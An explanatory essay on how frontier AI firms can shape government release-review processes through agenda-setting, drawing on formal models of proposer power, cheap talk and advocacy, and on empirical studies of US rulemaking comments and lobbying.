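# Designing AI release-policy processes that resist agenda-setting by affected firms

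## What a release decision is and how firms can shape it

A release decision determines whether, when, to whom and on what conditions an AI model becomes available outside the company that developed it. Governments care most about these decisions for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, because the abilities that help a programmer or chemist can also help someone plan an attack. Until recently, developers mostly made these decisions alone. Governments have now begun to write rules for testing and releasing frontier models, and they rely on the companies the rules will bind for much of their information.

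Regulators of drugs, telecommunications and pollution have depended on the firms they regulate in the same way for decades. A firm can argue openly for the outcome it wants. It can also influence earlier on which questions officials ask and which measurements they trust, and this may largely settle the result before anyone votes. Four procedures may offer some protection: public comment on draft rules, independent expert panels, reviewers assigned to find fault, and disclosure of who paid for the evidence. Most evidence on how well these procedures work comes from outside AI.

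### From internal use to open weights

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems whose every component anyone can download. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the division of models into open and closed a false dichotomy. Release rules now deal mostly with four forms of release.

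In internal use, only the developer's staff and systems run the model. The model may already be doing consequential work before any release. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal research system may also be able to change experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that outsiders have little oversight of internal use.

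Release to trusted partners comes next. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). OpenAI ran a similar programme, and each company chose its own partners. By July the White House had begun to choose the partners itself, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though an official denied that the White House approves releases.

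With paid access, customers use the model through an app or programming interface while the model stays on servers the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse and cut off a user. It can also update or withdraw the model with little disruption, which *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024) gives as a reason to widen access in steps.

Openly releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, removes that control. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, modify it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Limiting downloads to approved users helps only somewhat, because users can pass the files on. Solaiman cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose makers planned to offer hosted access first and the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

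People can use these differences to steer a decision. A company that wants to publish its weights is in a stronger position if officials compare open weights only with no release than if they also consider six months of paid access before the weights are published.

### The choices inside a release policy

A rule on releases has to say which models it covers. Firms have an incentive to stay just outside its definitions and thresholds, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists such gaming among the unsolved problems of classifying AI systems. Even a rule's basic scope can be unclear. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use "remains an open question".

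The rule must also name the harms that testers will look for. Testers can measure a model's skill at writing attack code by giving it tasks. Damage to fundamental rights is much harder to infer from a model's performance, so a policy built on capability tests tends to leave it out, whether or not anyone intends it.

The developer can then test the model itself, hire a contractor to do it, or give the model to a government laboratory. Governments disagree about which laboratory that should be. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then reversed its position in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

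Deciding what score counts as a failure is perhaps the least visible choice and the one with the most room for manoeuvre. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier developers mostly set their own limits, expressed as capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger some response. Crossing a threshold rules out release at one company but calls for stronger safeguards at another. Many developers also leave out the safety margin that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires to cover errors in the tests.

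Some developers instead measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, which can be a competitor's latest model. If a rule allows each new model 10 per cent more risk than the riskiest one already on the market, risk will more than double after eight releases that each use the full allowance (1.1 to the eighth power is about 2.14), even though every model passes.

Finally, a release decision depends on how long officials have to review a model and what happens if they do not act. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before wider release, down from 90 in a draft, according to Tom's Hardware. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, so the default is release. The default determines who benefits from delay. If a model goes out unless officials object, a slow or understaffed agency helps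 the developer. The same slowness hurts applicants for new drugs, which stay off the market until officials approve them.

### Setting the agenda

Political scientists studied a version of this problem long before AI. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied power in the city of New Haven by looking at concrete decisions and asking who had successfully initiated or vetoed proposals. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method misses a second face of power, the ability to sustain values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues from coming up for decision.

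Bachrach and Baratz take their best illustration from Dahl's own material. A citizens' commission in New Haven never vetoed the mayor's redevelopment proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the commission could instead have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike. Both explanations fit the same record, so counting wins and losses cannot show which is correct.

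Agenda-setting means shaping which questions, options, measures and defaults a decision-maker considers before choosing. In an invented example, a company called Arden wants to publish the weights of a new model, and a five-member commission must first decide whether the model gives serious help to people attacking computer networks. The commissioners have never measured this, so Arden offers the test it already uses, which puts 200 written questions on network security to the model with its safeguards switched on. A score of 60 per cent or more counts as dangerous. The model refuses many of the questions and scores 41 per cent, so the commission votes unanimously for release.

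Another test would have first removed the safeguards, as anyone with the weights can do, then connected the model to ordinary hacking tools and given it a day to break into a practice network. Suppose the model would have succeeded in seven of ten attempts. The commissioners never rejected this test because nobody proposed it to them, and Arden neither lied nor lost a vote.

In ordinary lobbying, Arden's representatives would have met commissioners and urged them to vote yes. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this kind of advocacy from agenda-setting, drawing on interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of industry influence in 15 of 17 interviews, and advocacy, which includes private meetings and social events, in 13. Experts described companies choosing the metrics for safety and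 fairness, and promoting their own voluntary safety policies as the starting point for regulation. A former congressional staffer compared debating companies on technical details to debating the military with the military's own statistics. The sample was small, recruited partly through referrals, and included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews are decent evidence of what informed observers saw, but weak evidence of how much any rule changed as a result.

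Regulatory capture concerns where policy ends up. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as a persistent or recurring shift in regulation from serving the public to serving the regulated firms, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A firm can set the agenda without capturing anyone, for instance when the test it proposes is the best available. Capture can also happen in other ways, such as through the prospect of a well-paid job for a cooperative official. Agenda-setting doesn't require a plan either. Bachrach and Baratz thought that a dominant group might be unaware of its dominance because nobody had ever seriously challenged it, and Arden's engineers may sincerely believe in their 200 questions.

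### Why firms have to be in the room

Excluding companies from the process would be the wrong solution, because they hold the models and the records of how people use them, and employ many of the people who understand both. For this reason, Wei and colleagues call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable." A commission that refused to hear from Arden would have had trouble testing the model at all.

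Useful information from firms tends to come mixed with self-serving selection. The former staffer in the interviews recalled a hearing at which witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, some of them former senior officials, gave Congress real expertise on cybercrime along with points that suited their employer. Companies also withhold information, and one interviewee noted how little OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4 compared with earlier models. Scholars call the broader problem information capture, in which firms gain control over a decision through the volume, complexity or selection of the information that reaches the regulator.

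Solaiman argues that developers are likely to understand their own systems best, but that a single organisation rarely has the range of expertise needed to understand a system's effects on the world. This suggests a workable division in which developers must supply models, data and explanations, and other people have the authority to decide what to measure and what result is good enough.

### Four tools and when they act

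Notice-and-comment is the standard American procedure for making regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may send written comments, and the agency must consider them before it issues the final version. A security researcher could have used this procedure to tell Arden's commission that its test left out hacking tools, but only after officials had spent months building a rule around that test. Scholars call this earlier period the pre-proposal stage.

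An independent advisory body is a standing panel of outside experts that works under rules on membership and conflicts of interest. Because an agency can consult it before drafting anything, it is the tool best placed to affect the choice of test. The agency can also ask it later to judge a particular model. Much of the panel's independence depends on who writes its questions and who funds its members. In 10 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts raised industry influence over academia, where researchers often need a company's computers to study large models.

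Adversarial review comes later, after a developer has filed its case for release and before officials decide. The agency assigns a person or team to find flaws in that case. Developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy in a specific setting, and these give reviewers specific claims to challenge. But if the reviewer is told only to check Arden's arithmetic, the 200 questions will go unchallenged.

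Funding disclosure requires people to state who paid for a study, a comment, an expert or an organisation. It can apply whenever evidence enters the docket, the official file of a decision. Disclosure adds no new tests or options, so it works only if readers act on it, by discounting a paid claim or looking for evidence from someone else.

### What would show that a tool works

Carpenter and Moss regard a match between the final rule and what the industry wanted as "deeply insufficient" for a finding of capture. Firms may also benefit as a by-product of good regulation or of a bureaucratic mistake. Carpenter and Moss also quote the economist Roger Noll, who saw a danger of tautology, since every regulation redistributes income and a researcher who looks for winners will always find some.

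They ask for three things instead. The accuser must state what the public interest required, in terms that someone could show to be wrong. The evidence must show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's. It must also show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since it would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have cited this famous letter ever since as a sign of capture, but it falls short of the standard because it contains only Olney's prediction and no evidence of what the commission later did.

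*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in The New Rambler, calls Carpenter and Moss's definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that they could not point to one case that indisputably meets it. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture, and think false accusations are the more common error. Their requirement of intent is especially hard to apply to agenda-setting. If Bachrach and Baratz are right that the most successful manoeuvres leave no trace in any specific decision, intent will be hardest to prove in the cases where influence is greatest.

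The test for a tool is narrower and does not depend on anyone's motives. A tool has limited industry framing only if the options, measures or conclusions differ from what they would have been without it. If Arden's commission had invited comments, received 4,000 and kept the 200 questions and the 60 per cent line, the public would have taken part without changing the framing. If one comment had led the commission to add the practice network, the tool would have worked, even if the model had then passed. Partial success also counts, because Moss and Carpenter treat capture as a matter of degree. They suspect that most regulatory systems suffer from a weak form of it, which makes rules less useful to the public but not harmful on balance.

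The tool's effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the decision an agency would have made without it. A change between the draft and the final rule is weak evidence because the agency might have made it anyway. Stronger evidence comes from comparing similar decisions with and without the tool, or from an experiment that assigns the tool at random.

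## Models of agenda-setting and of procedures that counter it

Researchers comparing decisions made with and without a tool learn more if they know in advance what difference to look for. Arden had two advantages over its commission, because it made the only proposal and knew more. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of both advantages. In a formal model, they specify what each participant wants, what each knows and when each acts, then work out what participants pursuing their own goals would do. The results hold only under those assumptions. Most of this work predates frontier AI by decades, and the examples about release reviews below are adaptations with invented numbers.

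### The power to make the only proposal

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models American referendums on local spending. A school superintendent proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending defaults to a level that the law sets and the superintendent cannot change. The superintendent wants the largest budget that will pass and knows what every voter wants. Each voter has a favourite level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is above or below that level. There is one vote, and only the superintendent can make a proposal.

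The same structure fits a negotiation over how long a government may examine an AI model before release. Suppose the government's ideal review is 60 days, the firm's is 20, and each side cares only about how far the outcome is from its ideal. The firm proposes a length, and the government can only accept or reject it. If the default is 0 days, rejection means no review, so the government would accept any length up to 120 days and the firm gets its ideal of 20. If the default is 50 days, the government will reject anything shorter, so 50 days is the best the firm can get.

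The firm still makes the only proposal in the second case, but the outcome is 10 days from the government's ideal instead of 40. The new default has therefore removed three-quarters of what the firm gained from being the only proposer. The table gives the result for other defaults, counting a tie as acceptance.

| Default (days) | Reviews the government would accept | Firm proposes | Distance from the government's ideal |
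|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 120 | 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 to 90 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 to 70 | 50 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 only | 60 | 0 |
| 80 | 40 to 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 110 | 10 to 110 | 20 | 40 |

A default of 110 days is as good for the firm as a default of no review, because the government dislikes 110 days so much that it will accept 20 to avoid it. Romer and Rosenthal describe the fallback as a threat that grows as the fallback gets worse for voters. In their example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. Voters will agree to spend more on the new bridge if the old one is in worse condition, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. They doubted zero-base budgeting for the same reason. If funding for an indispensable programme drops to zero unless legislators renew it, the agency that runs the programme can ask for more.

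Banning each frontier model until officials approve its release is a strong default only if officials would be willing to keep the ban in place. If hospitals and the armed forces are waiting for the model, officials may accept weak conditions to get it released, and the firm will know that.

In their setter model, Romer and Rosenthal assumed certainty and a single vote, and they left open whether competition to make the proposal would eliminate the proposer's advantage. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The lesson about defaults can fail when there is more than one vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (2023), Ali, Bernheim and colleagues let the proposer return with new proposals, each adapted to whatever the last vote left in place. The proposer then gets her favourite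 outcome whatever the initial default, even though the voters anticipate later proposals.

That result needs a group of voters and a rich enough set of policies. For example, a commission might have three members, one of whom cares only about tests for cyberattack skills, one only about biology tests and one only about outside audits. The law requires all three safeguards by default. A firm proposes dropping the audits, and the two commissioners who don't care about audits approve. It then proposes dropping the biology tests, and finally the cyber tests, and each proposal passes two to one. A single agency deciding only on the number of days doesn't have this weakness, because it will never accept a shorter review in place of a 50-day one. So a good default protects a committee much less if the firm can keep proposing changes to one safeguard at a time.

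If the agency can rewrite any proposal freely, the proposer may have less reason to study the problem. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, studied legislatures that restrict amendments to bills from specialist committees. They argued that the restriction can serve the whole legislature by giving the committee a reason to acquire expertise. The argument is stronger for an expert panel whose aims are close to the agency's than for a developer that wants a short review. The developer also needs little encouragement to study its own model.

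### Advice from someone with a stake

A default helps an agency that knows what it wants, but Arden's commissioners did not know which test was right and had to ask. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses advice from an informed person whose interests differ somewhat from the decision-maker's. Economists call this cheap talk because the adviser can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it.

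Suppose the right review for a new AI model lasts between 0 and 60 days, with every length equally likely, and only the firm knows the right length. Officials want the right length. The firm always wants a review 10 days shorter, and officials know this. If officials accepted the firm's figure, the firm would subtract 10 days. If they added 10 days back, the firm would subtract 20, and soon officials could learn nothing from the firm's figures.

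A vaguer message can still be credible. In the most informative equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which neither side gains by departing, the firm reports only whether the right review length is above or below 50 days. Officials then choose the middle of the reported range, which is 55 days if the firm says above and 25 if it says below. When the right length is exactly 50 days, the firm would like 40, so it is indifferent between the two responses, which both miss by 15 days. It prefers the 25-day review when the right length is below 50 and the 55-day review when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

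The closer the firm's interests are to the officials', the more it can credibly report. If the firm here wanted only 2 days less than officials did, it could credibly report which of four ranges the answer lies in. If it wanted at least 15 days less, it could credibly report nothing, and officials would set 30 days every time. Partial communication is the best case, because there is always also an equilibrium in which officials ignore whatever the firm says. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that messages take this form and confirms the theorem.

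The vagueness also hurts the firm. A model that needs 5 days of review gets 25, because the firm cannot prove that 5 is enough. Firms therefore have some reason of their own to want tests that outsiders can verify.

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) examines whether a decision-maker gains from hearing a second expert when both are fully informed and speak in turn. The second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, in which case a chance for rebuttal can bring out everything they know. By this reasoning, five developers who all want short reviews are no more useful than one as advisers on review length, though they could be more useful on a rule that would delay only some of them. These results depend heavily on both experts being fully informed, and a critic without access to the AI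 model is not.

### Evidence that a firm can withhold but not fake

Firms often have to submit evidence that officials can check, such as test logs. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from this other standard case, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Officials can then draw inferences from a firm's silence.

Suppose the commission knows that Arden ran ten tests, but Arden submits only nine results. A suspicious commission will assume that the missing result is as bad as possible. Arden would then do better to submit it unless it really is that bad, in which case the commission's assumption is correct. Arden therefore gains nothing by withholding the result, even if no opponent challenges its evidence.

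Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed when officials can get the information they need from parties with a stake in the decision. If officials are strategically sophisticated and know both the relevant variables and what the informant wants, competition among informants may be unnecessary. If they lack that knowledge or sophistication, competition is not always enough. When the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can make up for much of what officials lack, because each side has a reason to supply what the other leaves out. In other settings officials need both competing informants and their own scepticism.

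Arden's commissioners would have failed for lack of knowledge, because they had never heard of the test with the practice network and so could infer nothing from its absence. A second informant could have told them about it, but only one who knew about the test and wanted a stricter result. Having more informants can also make silence harder to interpret. Officials know whom to suspect when only one party could have supplied the missing evidence, but when two opposed parties could each have supplied it, neither takes the full blame for keeping quiet. In some later models, each party may then look less hard for evidence.

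### Paying people to disagree

A firm can withhold only evidence that exists, and Arden may never have run the harder test. Someone has to be willing to gather the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked in *Advocates* whether to give that job to one neutral investigator or to two people on opposite sides.

In one model, a decision-maker can leave things as they are or move in either of two directions, and there may be evidence for each. Investigators look for this evidence, which takes effort that nobody else can observe. They can hide evidence but cannot forge it, and their reward can depend only on the final decision. Suppose a commission has drafted safeguards. It tightens or loosens them if it receives evidence for only that change, and keeps the draft if it receives evidence for both changes or neither.

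If one person searches for arguments on both sides and finds a good one for loosening and a good one for tightening, the two cancel, the draft stands, and she appears to have found nothing. Suppose each search costs her $10,000 in effort and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. One search then leads to a change in the draft 40 per cent of the time, and two searches do so 48 per cent of the time, since she must succeed on exactly one side. Because the second search adds only 8 percentage points, it is worth her effort only if the bonus for a change is at least $125,000. At that bonus, her expected pay is $60,000 for $20,000 of effort.

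The commission could instead hire two advocates and pay each only if the draft moves her way. Each wins when she finds something and her opponent doesn't, which happens 24 per cent of the time, so a bonus of about $41,700 covers the $10,000 cost of her search on average. The commission gets both searches for an expected $20,000, a third of what it would pay the neutral investigator. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would persuade the neutral investigator to do both.

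The result depends heavily on tying people's pay to the decision. An agency that could observe their effort could pay for it directly. But even when pay can depend on the information agents hand over, Kim (2014) found in *Partisan Advocates* that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially when the partisans argue against each other.

The developer is already an advocate in a release decision, because it earns money if the model is released. There is usually no opponent with a comparable reward and comparable access to the model. Advocates also hide whatever hurts their own side, so a critic alone would bias the record in the other direction. The argument for adding critics therefore supports having both them and the developer present their cases to a third party who decides.

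### Procedures that decide whose interests count

The discussion so far has assumed that the agency chooses its own advisers and rules, but in practice a legislature makes many of these choices beforehand. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) starts from the problem that elected politicians hand decisions to officials whom they have little time to watch. Politicians can monitor officials and reward or punish them afterwards. They can also control them in advance through procedural rules on who may take part, what evidence officials must consider and who has to prove what.

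Political scientists use the term "stacking the deck" for procedures that let the groups that won in the legislature keep their advantage for as long as the procedure lasts, without having to win again each time. Suppose a law requires an agency to consult developers before it sets a danger threshold and mentions no other group. The law sets no threshold itself, but it gives developers an early hearing on every future one. If it also requires the agency to prove that a model is dangerous, missing evidence favours release. A law that guaranteed security researchers the same early hearing would also stack the deck. On this view, it is more useful to ask whom a procedure helps than whether it is neutral.

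The theory assumes that politicians have a lot of foresight, and procedures do not always help the people they were meant to help. Congress restructured Medicare's payments to doctors in a way that would raise some fees and cut others. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Balla (1998) examined how the agency responded to comments on the new system and found it more responsive to physicians who expected cuts than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Balla concluded that some procedures may not be how Congress influences the agency, not that Congress has little influence over it.

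### When everything has to be considered

Rules that open an agency to evidence can favour whoever has the most of it, which is the central claim of the theory of information capture in Wagner (2010), *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. American law sets almost no limit on the length or quality of the comments that an agency must consider. Speakers who go on too long usually lose their audience, but an agency has no right to stop listening, so participants can add material at little risk. Wagner calls the absence of this restraint "filter failure".

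The burden falls unevenly. Suppose Arden and its consultants file 20,000 pages on a draft rule with a 60-day comment period, and a small charity has one analyst who can read 50 pages a day. By the deadline she will have read 3,000 pages, or 15 per cent. The charity may reasonably decide to drop out. The agency then loses the charity's opinion and its help in sorting the important claims from the padding. Wagner writes that a participant "need not convince his opponents of the merits of his case" if he can exhaust them.

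This is a serious problem for the reasoning about withheld evidence, which assumes that somebody reads everything a firm submits. If Arden puts its worst result on page 14,000, it has disclosed the result, so the commission has no silence from which to infer anything. A rule that forces firms to disclose more could make this problem worse.

Wagner's theory can apply without bad intent or weak officials. A firm's lawyers may file everything to be careful, and an agency may produce an enormous rule to protect itself in court. This makes the theory broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, but also harder to test, because a long docket may instead reflect a difficult subject. Wagner argues from legal doctrine and draws mainly on American pollution and toxics rules, but offers no formal model or threshold for when information becomes excessive.

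Her remedies are meant to reduce the incentive to submit too much information. Courts could defer more to an agency when a rule had vigorous and balanced participation. Agencies could appoint advocates for unrepresented interests, or let staff write early drafts free from lobbying and lawsuits. Isolating staff early would keep the firm from controlling the first draft, but it would also cut them off from a source of information they need, unless developers still had to hand over their data.

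### Predictions for the four tools

Studies of any of these tools should account for the default. If drug regulators' decisions look more independent than decisions about AI models, some of the difference attributed to the regulators' expert committees may be due to their stricter default.

Because comments arrive so late, notice-and-comment should change details more often than it changes the options or the main measure. It should have the most effect when well-informed people with opposed interests take part, and less as the docket gets longer and more technical. Firms are also likely to put much of their effort into the pre-proposal stage, and researchers have looked for this pattern in contacts with officials before American proposals on toxic air pollution. Evidence that lopsided, highly technical dockets regularly led agencies to adopt a new central test would count against Wagner's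 argument.

The mix of interests on an independent advisory body should matter more than the number of members. If three industry experts already want the same thing, adding a fourth who agrees with them should change little, but adding an equally informed member with the opposite leaning should change the advice. A panel that can write its own questions and make its own proposals should shift outcomes more than one that only answers the agency's questions, because answering questions leaves the monopoly on proposals in place.

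Adversarial reviewers should find more flaws than neutral reviewers with the same budget, if they are rewarded for finding them and have access to the evidence. The advocates model gives no reason to expect that assigning someone to object without a reward will help much. Experiments on devil's advocates are relevant here because they compare people told to disagree with people who actually disagree.

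Funding disclosure has the weakest support in theory. In Crawford and Sobel's model, officials already know the adviser's exact bias, yet in the example they still learn only whether the answer is above or below 50 days. Knowing the bias keeps them from being misled on average, but it doesn't recover the detail the adviser withholds. Disclosure should therefore change how much weight readers give a claim mostly when the readers are experts and the funding was previously hidden. It should have almost no effect on how they read a report that already has Arden's name on the cover.

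## Statistical studies of public comments and private meetings

American agencies publish their proposed rules, the comments they receive and their reasons for the final text. Most of the statistical evidence on notice-and-comment rulemaking comes from these records, which let researchers count who took part and code how the text changed.

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters, but not other commenters, had an important influence on the content of final rules. Business influence grew with businesses' share of the comments. Earlier studies had not found this bias.

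Even influential comments may change only details. According to *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the substance significantly less often. Agencies answered objections to a rule's legal basis at length but rarely changed the policy because of them.

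Studies like these compare the proposed rule with the final one, so they miss anything that happened before the proposal. If Arden's 200 questions were already in the commission's draft and stayed in the final rule, a researcher would record no change and no influence by Arden.

### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) also covers the earlier period, following 90 rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from the first entries in the docket until after the final version. Each rule limited toxic emissions from one industry, such as boat manufacturing or coke ovens. The law required EPA to base its limits on what the cleanest plants in the industry already achieved, so the agency needed technical facts that the industry was best placed to supply. EPA also had a reputation for resisting gifts, bribes and offers of future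 jobs. Wagner and colleagues therefore thought any tilt towards industry was more likely to come from the procedure than from compromised staff.

On average, EPA took almost four years to develop each proposed rule and recorded 178 contacts with outside groups during that time. About 86 of these were exchanges with industry that followed formal requests for information, and another 84 were informal letters, calls and meetings with industry. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule, and public-interest groups averaged 0.7.

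EPA started more than a third of the informal written exchanges with firms, so some of them were officials looking for facts. The law did not require EPA to log early contacts, so the true numbers may be higher. Former employees suggested that staff did not consider who had made a contact when deciding whether to log it.

Some firms did much more than answer questions. A corporate official told the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese about leading a nine-month effort to turn the company's operating practices into a draft regulation. The company gave EPA the resulting 300-page document, which included technical data, before the agency had really started work. The official thought it had "a tremendous impact."

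The imbalance was smaller but still large during EPA's public comment periods, which usually lasted 60 to 90 days. Industry filed an average of 35 comments per rule, or 81 per cent of the total, compared with 57 per cent from business in Yackee and Yackee's sample. Public-interest groups filed an average of 2.4 comments per rule, and filed none on more than half of the rules.

In its explanation of each final rule, EPA discussed an average of 22 significant issues from the comments, and it changed the rule on about 13 of them. Law students who coded the direction of each change found that 83 per cent weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

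EPA rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. Weakening changes also rose with the number of comments from public-interest groups, so the correlation doesn't by itself show that industry comments caused the changes. Wagner and colleagues attribute the public-interest pattern to industry commenting more whenever public-interest groups do. Alternatively, long, contentious rules may attract comments from everyone and also contain more requirements that EPA can cut.

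The coding has other weaknesses. EPA usually did not say who had asked for a change, so the coders assumed that weakening changes came from industry. They could not reliably distinguish large changes from small ones. They also often disagreed, and the agreement score for the least reliable variable was only 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. The direction of the tilt is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

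EPA might also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted, expecting industry to bargain them down. Wagner and colleagues doubt this because courts examine each objection separately and give an agency no credit for meeting industry halfway. They also cite court decisions on challenges to six of the rules. Environmental groups won five of these cases, and in some of them judges criticised EPA for failing to protect public health as the law required. These rulings are better evidence of harm than a count of changes, although six cases are few and environmental groups presumably sued where they expected to win.

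Public-interest groups had a large effect on when EPA issued rules. EPA issued 73 per cent of the rules under court-ordered deadlines, which these groups had probably won by suing over missed deadlines. Such suits are cheap and almost always succeed. But Wagner and colleagues suspect that the hurry made EPA depend even more on industry for information. A short deadline for reviewing an AI model could have the same effect if no one but the developer can supply test results in time.

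### Private contacts and the direction of a proposal

Wagner and colleagues could tell from the EPA records who talked to officials before the proposal, but not what the conversations changed, because they had no earlier draft to compare with the proposal. Susan Webb Yackee partly solved this problem by using advance notices, which agencies sometimes issue before writing a proposal to describe what they might regulate and ask for comments. A researcher can compare the notice with the later proposal to see which way the agency moved.

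In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2011), Yackee studied 19 rules at seven transport-related agencies. Coders recorded whether each agency had moved towards more or less regulation and what each commenter had wanted. Her team then telephoned the commenters to ask about ex parte contacts, which are private communications between an interested party and an official about a pending decision. Of the 126 people who answered this question, 49 reported such a contact, most often a face-to-face meeting.

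After statistical adjustments, Yackee estimated that the agency had a 58 per cent chance of moving in the direction a commenter wanted if the commenter had no private contact, and an 82 per cent chance if they did. Commenters with private contact were also more likely to have given officials data, studies or suggested wording for the rule.

The difference seemed to be larger when agencies withdrew a rule. Private contact was associated with a chance of success 41 percentage points higher on the seven rules agencies withdrew, compared with 18 points higher on the 12 they completed. Yackee calls this result only suggestive because the estimate for withdrawn rules is based on 41 people.

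Businesses did not dominate these private conversations. They accounted for 31 per cent of the people with ex parte contacts, the same share as citizens, unions, academics and public-interest groups combined. Government officials, mostly from state transport departments, made up 39 per cent. Businesses also rated their own contacts as less influential than the other groups rated theirs. The extreme imbalance at EPA may therefore have come more from the technical subject and who held the data than from private meetings. Wagner (2025) later studied rulemaking deliberations at several agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission, and also found substantial variation between them.

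The main reason for caution about Yackee's estimate is that officials may prefer to meet people whose requests they already find reasonable, in which case that existing agreement would lead to both the meeting and the success. Her sample also includes only people who filed written comments, on rules where the agency or Congress chose to invite early comments. Still, she observed the stage that most other researchers had to leave out, and her result held when she controlled for other forms of lobbying and for the rule's complexity and importance.

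### Rules that never appear

Bachrach and Baratz worried most about proposals that nobody makes. Alex Acs and Cary Coglianese looked for signs of this in 2008–2014 records from 69 federal agencies, according to The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process*. Agencies proposed 25 per cent fewer rules when business lobbying was one standard deviation (a common measure of variation) higher. Those that faced more lobbying also proposed fewer rules that they themselves considered significant.

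Acs and Coglianese also found that an agency was almost certain to withdraw a proposed rule when businesses that had recently spent heavily on lobbying the agency filed comments against the rule. The researchers think lobbying works partly by warning officials which firms are able and willing to fight them in Congress, the White House or the courts. Older lobbying seemed to have less effect, which fits this explanation because it is weaker evidence of what a firm would do now.

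These findings are correlations, and firms choose when and where to lobby. If they lobby hardest when they expect new rules, proposals should rise with lobbying, which makes the drop in proposals more striking. But firms may also spend their money on agencies that already look likely to back down, so the data are not enough to fully separate the effect of intimidation from firms' good judgement about where to lobby.

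Firms get another private opportunity to influence a draft rule when it goes to the White House, where the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews important rules and meets outside groups. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee compared records of these meetings with the changes made to agencies' rules during review. More lobbying was associated with more extensive changes of substance, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. The process also tended to favour business lobbyists, who typically wanted weaker protections. The Center, an advocacy group critical of OIRA, reads the findings as further evidence that the office is "fundamentally deregulatory". Even when an agency runs an open comment process, another part of government can later change the result.

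Firms have a good legal reason to act early. Courts may reject a final rule that goes too far beyond the proposal, because the public could not comment on the new parts. An agency that accepts a fundamental change may have to publish a second proposal and take comments again. Arden's commission could easily grant a request to delete a question, but it would have to start over if it adopted the practice network in response to a comment.

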